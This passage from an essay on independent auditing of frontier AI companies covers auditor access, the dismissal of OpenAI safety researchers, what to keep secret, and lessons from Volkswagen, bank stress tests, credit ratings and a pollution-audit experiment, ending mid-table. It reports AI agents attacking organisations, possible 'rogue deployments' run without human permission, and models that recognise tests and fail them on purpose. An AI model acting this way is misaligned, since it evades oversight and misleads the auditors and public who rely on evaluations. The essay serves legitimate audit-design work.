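After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, a different kind of access. They examined internal records of the incident instead of testing a model. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that three researchers at first had two days on site, and six days in total after two further invitations. METR counted more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. If the three had split these up to read them all in six eight-hour days, each would have had to read one every seven or eight seconds.

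They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, and warned in their report that the agents have much worse judgment than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details. The investigation still revealed the scale of the attack, so even short access can be very useful. But after only a few days with a very large archive, investigators can be much more confident about what they found than about what wasn't there.

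Anthropic's agreement with METR, announced on 15 October, comes closest so far to meeting the letter's fifth condition. Reuters reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. The letter allows an exception for customer data but not for the other two. Architecture could matter for some claims, since a model's design may affect how much of its reasoning people can read.

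Anthropic's other evaluators get less access. SecureBio is in the lowest of the three access tiers and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the company's August risk report. Anthropic has also named the consultancy Accenture as an embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, which is hard to reconcile with the letter's condition that evaluators have no other significant business with the company.

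OpenAI named four assessors a month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying the assessors will receive some of the internal resources its own researchers use, such as source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* show that the agreements differ widely.

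| Assessor | What it will examine | Access | Main limit | Details from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert the developer's controls, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, with "scoped rules of access" | OpenAI can withhold information on technical, security or intellectual-property grounds | Apollo Research, Mother Jones |
| Goodfire | The internals of models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | The main audience is OpenAI's own researchers | ITPro, Mother Jones |
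| METR | Alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | "Agreed access", not further defined | Narrower than METR's own proposal of October | ITPro, Mother Jones |
| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks with a handful of models, at least one of them internal-only | No published results on internal-only models | Transluce |

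Altman promised to match Anthropic's employee-level access. Transluce, which negotiated one of the agreements, says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, also argues that the agreements fall well short of the promise. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious limit, because the July attack began in one of OpenAI's own tests, not in a public product.

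Auditors' access to staff is another weak point. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI responded that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

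Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme doesn't meet Altman's pledge. That seems right based on the published terms. The programme is still a large improvement on testing a model for a few days before release. Transluce and OpenAI plan a broader assessment in early 2027, after their pilot.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

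Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety and alignment employees, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that two of them had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face.

Korbak wrote that he had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he says the company told him orally that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong. He believes OpenAI really fired him for warning that people are losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni says OpenAI told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies sharing its intellectual property. Wang wrote that the firings are a warning to remaining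 employees not to raise concerns or work closely with outsiders.

OpenAI denies this. In a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, it said an investigation had confirmed that the three mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures. It added that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation, and that it hadn't fired anyone for raising safety concerns. According to KJZZ, the company also said it agreed with the recommendations in the employees' open letter and was still committed to outside evaluators.

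Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI's statements don't identify the information or the procedures. The employees feared, among other things, that the company would use the firings to break with METR. That hasn't happened so far, and OpenAI chose METR as an assessor in November. The effect on other employees is harder to observe. Even if OpenAI's account is accurate, an engineer who knows about a problem may now stay silent because they can't tell what was prohibited.

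Auditors need written rules on what employees may tell them. Before an audit starts, the company could list the topics and records that employees may discuss with the auditors, name someone who can quickly approve additions, and promise not to discipline anyone who stays within the list. Both sides could keep a log of what employees shared, which would help settle disputes about it later. The open letter's protection against retaliation covers evaluators but doesn't mention the employees who talk to them. Auditors also need a private channel for employees, because few people will report a problem if their employer has to join the conversation.

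### How to make sensitive access safe

Companies have good reasons to be careful about giving auditors access. Charnock and colleagues explain that a tester can work out a model's size and other design details from its output probabilities. An evaluator who works for several companies might also accidentally carry know-how from one to another. The tests can be dangerous too. Cyber evaluations sometimes run with lowered safeguards, and in August 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testing partners had found model activity that went beyond the intended boundaries of their cyber evaluations.

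If six auditors want to examine a filter that blocks help with biological weapons, two of them can see how the filter is built while the other four see only test results. Brundage and colleagues suggest this kind of split, with a strict non-disclosure agreement for those who see the most. The company can screen the two for security risks and conflicts of interest, as OpenAI does with Transluce's staff. The company should have to give a reason for rejecting anyone, because otherwise it could quietly remove the most critical auditor.

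The two then work in the company's offices on the company's devices. Charnock and colleagues list safeguards from other industries, such as document rooms, escorts, and accounts that give access only to the necessary files and then expire. The system records every file the auditors open, which helps trace a leak. The record would also show the company what the auditors suspect, so its security staff should keep it from the teams under audit.

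The auditors can test the filter and the model through a controlled interface that allows some grey-box and white-box methods but doesn't let them copy the weights. If they switch the safeguards off, they need a test network at least as well isolated as the company's own, with someone watching its outgoing traffic.

Some material may be too sensitive for even two outsiders to read. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an AI system could summarise or analyse it for them. This calls for caution because Greenblatt has encountered unreliable AI analysis, and a company could tune the system to leave things out. At a minimum, one cleared auditor should compare a random sample of summaries with the originals.

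A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer that runs an agreed program on secret data and releases only the agreed result, so nobody has to be shown the data. The company could load its model and the auditor could load secret test questions. Both would see the score, but the auditor wouldn't see the model's weights and the company wouldn't see the questions. Charnock and colleagues note, however, that all parties still have to be online at the same time, and that such tools probably need to become easier to operate and more efficient on large computations before anyone can rely on them at scale. An enclave also runs only the tests that somebody thought of beforehand, so it can't replace an auditor who is free to explore the system.

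With a zero-knowledge proof, a company can prove a statement about secret data without revealing the data. For example, it could publish a short mathematical fingerprint of its model's weights before a test, then prove afterwards that the model with that fingerprint produced the recorded answers. This shows that nobody swapped in a safer model. If the company later gives the same kind of proof for answers from its public service, the auditor knows that customers are using the model that passed. These proofs need a great deal of computing for large models, and they work only for exact calculations, so they cannot show things like whether a safety committee took a warning seriously.

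All this takes staff time, and Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies appoint one person to coordinate with evaluators and use standard terms such as AEF-1 to shorten negotiations. They think the benefits of wider access might outweigh the drawbacks, partly because companies already volunteer for assessments that no law requires. This is weak evidence about deep access, since most of those assessments have involved only shallow access. The first results from the embedded programmes should provide more evidence.

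### When a company refuses access

A company's refusal to share information is evidence of a problem, but the strength of that evidence depends on what the company refused to share. Suppose that one company in five has a serious problem hidden in its test logs, that companies with a problem refuse to share their logs 60% of the time, and that the others refuse 20% of the time because they worry about leaks. After a refusal, the chance that the company has a problem rises from 20% to about 43%.

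Now suppose the auditor offers to send one vetted person to read the logs on site, on a company laptop. Perhaps only 5% of companies with nothing to hide would still refuse. If companies with a problem refuse as often as before, a company that refuses now has a 75% chance of having a problem. Auditors should therefore offer a secure alternative before they draw any conclusion from a refusal. The offer also lets honest companies show that their worry about leaks was real.

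Even 75% isn't proof, so the auditor shouldn't report that agents escaped, but can report that the company failed to show that they didn't. When a criterion requires the company to demonstrate containment, missing evidence means the company hasn't met it. If the auditor had to prove an escape instead, any company with bad logs would do better to withhold them.

The consequences of withholding material from an auditor should depend on how much the material matters. If the company withholds customer names and the auditor can follow the logs without them, a note in the report is enough. If it withholds the logs of its internal agents but provides everything about its public chatbot, the auditor can give a conclusion on the chatbot and mark internal containment as unverified. If it withholds so much that any overall conclusion would mislead readers, the auditor should decline to give one. Accountants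 have similar options when suitable criteria are missing.

Two of OpenAI's assessors have agreed terms that would support such reporting. Transluce will publish what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can say when OpenAI declines to confirm something. If Transluce found a problem only in an internal model, it could tell a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board but couldn't publish the result. A public report that describes no problems therefore wouldn't mean that Transluce found none in OpenAI's internal models.

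A company can also effectively refuse access by delaying it. If Transluce requests logs in the first week of its six-week pilot and gets them in the sixth, it may have too little time to examine them, even though the company never formally refused. Access terms should therefore set a deadline for each request, perhaps five working days, and let the auditor record as refused anything that arrives too late to examine.

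## What to publish and what to keep confidential

An auditor with full access still has to decide what to tell the public. The company will usually want to hold some of it back on the grounds that publication would be dangerous. That argument has four premises, and it needs all of them to hold for the same piece of information:

1. Publication would give something useful to an attacker, or to a developer who wants to pass a test without making its model safer.
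2. They don't already have it and can't easily get it.
3. The added harm would outweigh the benefit of letting outsiders check the audit.
4. No partial disclosure would do, such as a summary, a delayed release or a copy for trusted readers only.

A company has no good security reason to black out the fact that its chatbot refuses questions about nerve agents, because anyone can discover this by asking the chatbot. It has a much better argument for hiding the exact wording that gets past the refusals, because few people know the wording and many could misuse it. But that doesn't justify hiding the fact that such a wording exists, since the auditor can report this, and how serious it is, without printing the words.

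### When secrecy works

Countries that negotiate arms treaties face a similar problem. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) argues that inspections have to reveal enough to detect cheating but not so much that they threaten the inspected country's security. If detecting cheating takes more openness than a country can safely allow, no agreement is possible. The paper finds that this trade-off undermined arms control in Iraq after the Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and during the Cold War.

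A well-designed procedure can sometimes let inspectors check what they need to without exposing secrets. Under the nuclear treaties between the United States and Russia, inspectors could count the warheads on a missile while covers hid their design. AI audits have a further advantage because the inspector doesn't have to work for a rival. A company can show an auditor how it protects its model weights without revealing those protections to potential thieves. The trade-off between transparency and security is therefore much harsher for the public report than for the audit.

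Computer security experts tend to be more suspicious of secrecy. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs proposed that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A stolen key is quicker to replace than a whole system, and outside experts can find faults in a public design before an enemy does. The American law professor Peter Swire asked how far this principle extends beyond ciphers. In a post to the Full Disclosure mailing list, he wrote that he was trying to show settings where the slogan "no security through obscurity" is likely to be wrong.

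Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises Swire's view that the choice between publication and secrecy depends on how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. Publication is best when disclosure mainly helps defenders, as when many programmers can repair a widely used program, and secrecy is best when it mainly helps attackers, as with the defences of a military base. Information that greatly helps both should go only to defenders, if possible. Information that helps neither is probably already public, and there is little point in hiding it.

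Secrecy also works better against attackers who get only one try. A hidden alarm may catch a burglar on the first visit, but someone attacking a chatbot can send thousands of prompts until one gets past the filter. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) points to another factor in Swire's model, how much an attacker learns from each attempt. A filter that answers "blocked by rule 14" reveals more than one that only refuses. But an attacker can't work out the recipe for a pathogen by probing a filter that never reveals any of it.

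Developers can misuse published information too, as Goodhart's law predicts. The economist Charles Goodhart formulated the law in 1975 for statistics that governments use to control the economy, but it also applies to test scores. Suppose a model can take control of 40% of networks, and the auditor publishes all 59 test networks in advance. The developer could train the model not to take control of those 59, without changing what it does elsewhere, and it would pass the audit. On 59 new networks, the same model would have less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of passing.

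Publishing the pass mark doesn't create this shortcut. Even if a developer knows that the limit is 5%, its model can pass on unfamiliar networks only if it really breaks into few of them or detects that it is being tested.

### Volkswagen and the predictable test

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused Volkswagen of fitting about 482,000 diesel cars with software that recognised the official emissions test. The company later said some 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

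In the official test, a car ran on rollers in a laboratory, following a published pattern of speeds. According to the EPA's notice of violation, the software tracked the steering wheel, speed, air pressure and how long the engine had been running. When these matched the test, the car used its full emissions controls. On the road it weakened them, and nitrogen oxide emissions rose to between 10 and 40 times the permitted level.

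Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy in 2014 by driving three diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit and another 5 to 20 times, although both had met it in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit on the road too. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled the cars, but Californian regulators tested the repaired ones and found their emissions were still too high. The company admitted the deception only after regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesel models.

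The limit itself, 0.07 grams per mile, was public throughout. Publishing it did no harm, and the researchers needed it to show that anything was wrong. Volkswagen exploited the test's predictable driving pattern. After the scandal, the EPA kept the limit and the standard test but told carmakers it would also test cars in other conditions that drivers might normally meet, without saying which.

Keeping the test's speed pattern secret might not have been enough on its own to catch Volkswagen. A car on rollers can still detect that nobody is turning the steering wheel, and researchers uncovered the cheating because they tested the car on an ordinary drive.

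### The Federal Reserve's stress tests

American bank regulators have had a harder argument about how much of a test to publish. Every year the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, estimates how much the largest banks would lose in an imagined severe recession. Since 2020 the results have helped determine how much capital (shareholders' money that can absorb losses) each bank must hold. A bank that does well in the test can pay out more to its shareholders.

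The Fed already published the imagined recession and a general description of its models, but not enough detail for banks to reproduce the models' results. Bank associations sued for more openness in December 2024, and in October 2025 the Fed proposed to publish almost everything. *Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability* (Aiken, Williams and colleagues, 2025), a Fed staff memo, lists what the Fed would publish: each model's equations, variables and coefficients, its assumptions and limitations, the reasons for its design, and the alternatives.

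Under the proposal, the Fed would also publish each year's scenario around 15 October, take comments for at least 30 days, and settle the final version by 15 February. It would invite comments before any material change to a model. A change would count as material if it could move any bank's projected capital ratio by 0.2 percentage points, or move the banks' ratios by an average of 0.1 points.

Supporters thought rules with such large consequences should be open to inspection. Fed governor Waller (2025) argued in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* that publication would improve accountability, build confidence that the process is fair, and bring in feedback on the models. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, complained that the programme had always lacked "any meaningful appeals process", according to ABA Banking Journal (2025).

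Michael Barr, another governor, voted against. In a speech the month before, *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (Barr, 2025), he compared full disclosure to handing out the exam questions in advance. He described how some banks in the late 2010s bought short-term contracts that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the test. The contracts were cheap because investors thought such a recession extremely unlikely, and for some banks they cut projected losses by billions of dollars. In a real downturn, they would have become too expensive to keep renewing. Supervisors eventually dealt with the problem. It arose while the full equations were still secret, so secrecy evidently didn't prevent gaming, though publication could make it easier.

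Suppose, for example, that the published equations assume hotel loans would lose 4% in a recession, while a bank's own analysts expect 8%. The bank moves $10 billion into hotel loans from other loans that would lose 6% by either estimate. The projected loss on that $10 billion falls from $600 million to $400 million in the test, while the loss the bank's analysts expect rises to $800 million. An outside economist who reads the equations could point out that 4% is too low, but the bank has no reason to. Barr (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, warned of a "one-way ratchet" in which banks object only to errors that raise their capital requirements.

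Barr also expected banks to keep smaller safety margins and to neglect their own risk models in favour of the Fed's, so they would all miss the same dangers. The Fed's staff accepted that publication could encourage such a "model monoculture" and could delay changes while risks build up. Barr pointed out that the Fed couldn't take the models back if it came to regret publishing them.

Barr said that the proposed changes to three of the Fed's models would have made banks' projected capital look about $115 billion higher in the 2024 or 2025 test. That increase comes from gentler assumptions, not from transparency, since the Fed could have adopted the same assumptions in secret. The staff expected the whole package to leave capital requirements roughly unchanged, but Barr doubted that the offsetting changes would last.

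The Federal Reserve (2026) then froze the banks' capital requirements until 2027 so that it could first correct its models in response to comments. All 32 banks passed the test in June, with projected loan losses of more than $708 billion (Federal Reserve, 2026). We can learn little about gaming from these results because they didn't affect any bank's capital requirement.

The Fed adopted the reforms on 30 September by six votes to one, with Barr again dissenting (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). 鲍 reports in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, that banks with large trading operations will face two different market shocks each year, and that the larger loss will count. This should make it harder for banks to prepare for a single scenario. It will still take several years of results to find out whether publication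 weakened the test.

Barr's objections apply less strongly to an AI audit with secret test items. A bank that knows the scenario, the equations and its own accounts can calculate its result almost exactly and keep no more capital than it needs. A developer can't do this if it knows everything about the network test except which networks it will use. For a 90% chance of no successes in 59 runs, its model's true success rate must be no higher than about 0.18%, roughly 1/28 of the 5% limit. This uncertainty gives the developer a reason to keep the safety margin that Barr fears banks will give up.

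Barr's alternative is to set capital requirements mainly by published rules and keep the stress test as a flexible tool for finding problems. An AI auditor could similarly base the verdict on a public criterion and run additional, unannounced tests to decide what to investigate next.

### Six kinds of information

The four premises give different answers for different parts of an audit.

| Information | Useful for attack or gaming? | New to those who would misuse it? | More harm than benefit from full publication? | Would only complete secrecy do? |
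|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk thresholds | Slightly | Yes, if unpublished | No | No |
| Methods | Sometimes | Mostly not | Only for a few details | No |
| Held-out test items | Yes, for gaming | Yes, until they leak | Yes, while in use | No |
| Hazardous biological or chemical detail | Yes, for attack | Partly | Yes | No |
| Unrepaired weaknesses | Yes, for attack | Often | Yes, until repaired | No |
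| Trade secrets | Mostly to competitors | Usually | It varies | Rarely |

Withholding particular details is often justified, but complete secrecy almost never is, because partial disclosure is nearly always possible.

**Thresholds** should be public. A developer might aim just below the limit, but the people who set the limit can allow for that. Brundage and colleagues want audit criteria protected against gaming, and secret test items can do this even if the pass mark is public. Some thresholds need careful wording. If a company promises extra safeguards once a model can complete seven of the ten steps in making a weapon, it should publish "seven of ten" but describe the steps only in general terms.

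Audit methods are mostly familiar to specialists, and readers need them to judge a result. An auditor can disclose that the model had fifty attempts, a tool for running code and a prompt written by an expert. The prompt can stay private if it would help people attack real networks.

**Hazardous detail** is harder to judge because much of it is already in libraries. Suppose chemists write 200 questions about toxic agents, with correct answers, to test a model. Each fact may be public, but an error-free collection of them would save a novice months. No software update will make the collection harmless, so it may have to stay secret indefinitely. The auditor can still report who wrote the questions, how other experts checked them, and how often the model answered correctly.

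**Unrepaired weaknesses** can be published in detail once the company has repaired them. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in software, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. An AI auditor could tell the company at once and set a similar deadline, so that the company can't delay publication indefinitely. In the meantime, the public report could list "one severe weakness, reported on 3 March and still open on 1 June", so that customers could add their own protections. The deadline works badly for a model that anyone can download, because the developer can't repair the copies people already have. An arbitrator might need to extend it in that case, but the public should still learn that the weakness exists.

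**Trade secrets** need a separate argument. In a later article, described in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, Swire treats the effects of disclosure on security and on competition as largely independent questions. The price a company paid for its chips might interest a rival but wouldn't help a terrorist. The company may have a legitimate reason to keep that price confidential, but it shouldn't be able to cite security as the reason. Some information raises both concerns, such as a training method that would let other developers build dangerous models sooner.

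Companies should mark each redaction as commercial, security-related or both, because lost profit is a weaker reason than a likely attack for withholding evidence about a catastrophic risk. The auditor can often replace a commercial secret with a less precise statement that still shows whether the company met the criterion. If the criterion requires a company to spend at least 20% of its computing power on safety research and it spends 37%, the auditor can report "more than 20%". Readers couldn't tell from a range of "15% to 40%" whether the company had met the criterion.

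### Why models that recognise tests make secret items more important

Developers collect training data from the internet, so a published test can end up in it even if nobody means to cheat. A model may then know the answers, or recognise the task and behave unusually well. A model that has read hundreds of published hacking exercises may also learn their typical features, such as a small, tidy network with no employees and a file called "flag" on the last machine.

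Suppose a model would normally break into 10% of networks but deliberately fails whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises every published network, it always passes. If it recognises half of a set of new ones, it breaks into 5% overall and has only about a 5% chance of passing, which requires 59 runs without a break-in. If it recognises nine in ten, it breaks into 1% and passes about 55% of the time. Secret test items therefore help a great deal, but only if they also look like real work. Auditors can make them more realistic by basing them on ordinary use. They can also compare the model's behaviour in tests with records of what it does for customers, which is the closest AI equivalent of testing a Volkswagen on the road.

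Keeping items secret also takes continuing effort. Suppose 30 of the 59 networks leak and a developer trains its model to fail to break into them. A model that still breaks into 5% of the others now has about a 23% chance of passing, instead of just under 5%. Leaks can be hard to avoid if the auditor runs the test on the developer's servers, where the developer could record every item. Secure testing arrangements reduce this risk, but auditors still need to replace items regularly.

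Developers can use a test's published questions to generate similar ones for training. ISED concludes that evaluators must withhold a large proportion of the questions to reduce this risk substantially, but says that evaluators still disagree about the exact amount. If they publish the rest, they can compare a model's scores on the two parts. A model that gets 90% on the public questions and 60% on equally difficult private ones has probably seen the public ones.

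The drawback of keeping test items confidential is that outsiders can't find mistakes in them, and even expert-written tests contain many. Auditors can partly solve this by publishing old items when they replace them. Critics would find the errors late, but could still show whether last year's results were wrong and whether the people who wrote the test are careful.

### How evaluators draw the line

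UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the Canadian AI Safety Institute's post, published by ISED, as a case for maximum transparency. The Canadian institute wants openness to be the default, with exceptions for datasets with safety-critical content, findings from adversarial testing that would help malicious users, and test sets that developers could train on.

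It also distinguishes three audiences. The public should get enough to understand and assess the results, trusted bodies such as governments can get more sensitive material under controls, and developers may need full details of a weakness to repair it. For example, an evaluator who finds a way around a model's safeguards would tell the developer exactly how it works, but give the public only a high-level description that nobody could use to reconstruct it. If a dataset has to stay secret, the evaluator should explain how the dataset was created and checked, and might add some invented examples.

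This is a sensible way to divide the material, and the three grounds don't include protecting a company's commercial interests or hiding a pass mark. But the evaluator decides what to withhold, and the post doesn't provide for anyone to check that decision. An evaluator who wants to keep a client could describe an embarrassing finding as too dangerous to publish. Deciding who counts as trusted is also difficult, even between governments. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, argues that the British and American institutes should share some kinds of information with their counterparts abroad, withhold others, and decide the rest case by case.

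The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has started to run similar tests. In July 2026 it launched the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation, in which outside organisations supply unpublished data and a task, and developers volunteer models for testing. The first three tasks involve analysing images for quantum science, genomics and public safety. NIST promises in its *FAQs* to protect the data and the models as "controlled unclassified information", a US government category for sensitive material that isn't classified.

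The results are public. For each one, NIST (2026) plans to identify the model, dataset and task and report the measure used, the scores and their uncertainty, so readers can see how NIST measured a model without seeing the data. The programme is still small, with three tests and results from one model at its launch, and NIST warns against assuming that a model will do equally well on new tasks. The programme also sets no pass marks and doesn't test for dangerous abilities. But it shows that a public body can publish its methods while keeping its data secret, and a safety audit could do the same and add a pass mark.

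### Who sees what in the network-attack test

The table below applies these distinctions to the network-attack criterion. "Accredited auditors" are those a recognised body has approved to do this work. Their access depends on what the audit requires, and the secure arrangements described earlier still apply. The release dates are proposals, and statutory rules on redaction could override some of them.

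Someone other than the company or its auditor also has to certify that the public summary is fair, because the company wants a favourable summary and the auditor may want another contract. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a summarised or redacted report while giving the full one to boards, executives and sometimes regulators, which lets a few people outside the audit team compare the two. A second accredited auditor, chosen by the regulator, could make this comparison for every report.

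The reviewer would have to confirm that nothing left out would change a reasonable reader's conclusion. To check this, the reviewer could give the summary to one expert and the full report to another, then ask both whether the model passed and how worried they are about it. If the first expert is reassured and the second alarmed, the summary needs rewriting. The reviewer should sign a public statement, and an arbitrator can settle any dispute about a redaction.

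| Information | Public | Accredited auditors | Regulator | Company | Release of withheld parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold, confidence level and reasons | Everything | Everything | Everything | Everything | Nothing withheld |
| Method | Number of runs, tools, budget and scoring rule | Also the prompts and attack tools | Same as auditors | Same as the public | When auditors stop using them, if they would no longer help attackers |
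| Secret networks | How auditors chose them, their range of difficulty and a few old examples | All of them | All, on request | Only the old examples | When auditors replace them, normally within a year |
| Results of the runs | Successes, failures and the upper bound | Complete records | Complete records | The score and scoring reasons for each run | With the networks, except for dangerous details |
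| Working attack code that the model wrote | A general description | Only those who need it | On request | Only what it needs to repair its safeguards | After repair of the software it attacks; never if it would remain dangerous |
| Unrepaired weaknesses in the safeguards | Number, severity and age | Full details | Full details | Full details, immediately | After repair or 90 days, unless an arbitrator extends the deadline |
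| Trade secrets | What kind of information is missing, and why | Whatever the criterion requires | On request | Everything | When the commercial reason ends, with a yearly review |
| Public summary | The summary and the reviewer's signed statement | The second auditor compares it with the full report and certifies that it is fair | Both versions; it chooses the second auditor | Both versions, without the secret test material; it can correct facts | Published with the audit's conclusion |

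## Who chooses, pays and protects the auditors

Even when a public criterion for network attacks is detailed, the auditor still chooses the test networks, prompts and tools. An auditor that wants the company to hire it again next year can make each of those choices in the company's favour without breaking a published rule.

A company can get a lenient result even from honest auditors. Suppose a model should fail, but each auditor has a 10% chance of wrongly passing it through an ordinary error of judgment. If the company asks five auditors for their views before hiring one, it has about a 41% chance of finding at least one who would pass it. The company hires that auditor, who reports a sincere opinion, and readers never learn about the other four.

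### Four kinds of independence

Financial independence means that an auditor's income doesn't depend on its conclusions. Brundage and colleagues point out that fixing the fee in advance is not enough, because the auditor may still expect a favourable report to bring more work. METR avoids fees altogether. Its *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million from a group of philanthropists, and METR says that it has never accepted funding from AI companies and can't take donations from employees of frontier developers. It does use large amounts of free computing on the companies' models. Its founder, Barnes, writes in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that several companies provide this for research even when METR isn't evaluating them. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues instead that evaluators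 should receive fair pay, as auditors in established industries do.

Auditors also need to be free to choose their own methods. If a company only lets them repeat its own tests, it can determine the result even if it doesn't pay them. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to be able to widen the inquiry when they find something unexpected.

Control over publication is a separate issue. When METR first tested GPT-4 and Claude, it worked under non-disclosure agreements and had no right to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. In a statement reproduced in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it asked people not to say that it had "audited" either model. Its terms have since improved. The four companies in its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 could still withhold non-public evidence but reportedly had no editorial control.

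The need for continued access is the hardest pressure to remove. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, the California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan recounts evaluators telling her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." METR faces this pressure as much as a paid auditor does, because it can't examine an internal model unless the company lets it in.

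Some evidence suggests that evaluators can criticise a company without losing access. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the Frontier Risk Report's finding that agents inside the four companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they would run without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic and OpenAI both gave METR further access later that year. But by then the two companies' agents had attacked real organisations, and excluding a well-known critic would have looked bad. Outsiders also can't tell how many criticisms evaluators decided not to publish.

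### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Before the 2008 financial crisis, bond sellers could in effect shop for the rating they wanted, Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told Jefferson Public Radio. She thinks AI audits could repeat the mistake.

Suppose a bank wants the top rating for as much of a bundle of mortgages as possible. Two agencies would give that rating to 80% of the bundle and a third would give it to 90%, so the bank hires the third. The other two now have a reason to loosen their standards to win the next contract. The top rating means less than it did, even though the rating scale hasn't changed.

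*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites two studies of this problem. Griffin and Tang found that one agency's internal surveillance team judged complex bundles of debt more accurately than its business-oriented ratings team, so the agency evidently had people who could produce better ratings. The difference between the two teams' judgments also predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies, one agency paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business to lose.

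These comparisons suggest that commercial pressure biased the ratings, but other differences between the teams or agencies could explain the results. In 2008 New York's attorney general got the agencies to agree to charge for ratings upfront. This makes shopping for a favorable rating more expensive, because sellers must pay even for ratings they dislike, but sellers still choose the agency.

### The Gujarat experiment

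The best evidence comes from an experiment that Duflo and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential had been required to hire an auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollution and sent the regulator a report.

The system had strict rules on paper. Audit teams needed recertification every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify auditors who filed inaccurate reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study. At those prices, many auditors probably didn't take all the measurements.

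The experiment covered 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions during 2009 and 2010. For a randomly chosen half, Duflo and colleagues changed the system in four ways:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
2. They paid the auditor from a central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees ($900), which covered the average cost of the work and a small profit.
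3. They had engineering colleges repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, typically about ten days after the audit.
4. In the second year, they paid for accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the re-checks got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter got 40,000, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

The other plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors. Late in the second year, the colleges also made surprise re-checks at a sample of these plants so the researchers could compare the two systems.

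| Finding from the re-checks | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | About 29% | About 5% |
| Dust readings that auditors placed just under the limit (75% to 100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings that the re-checks placed in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Average understatement by auditors, all pollutants, in standard deviations | 0.30 | 0.09 |

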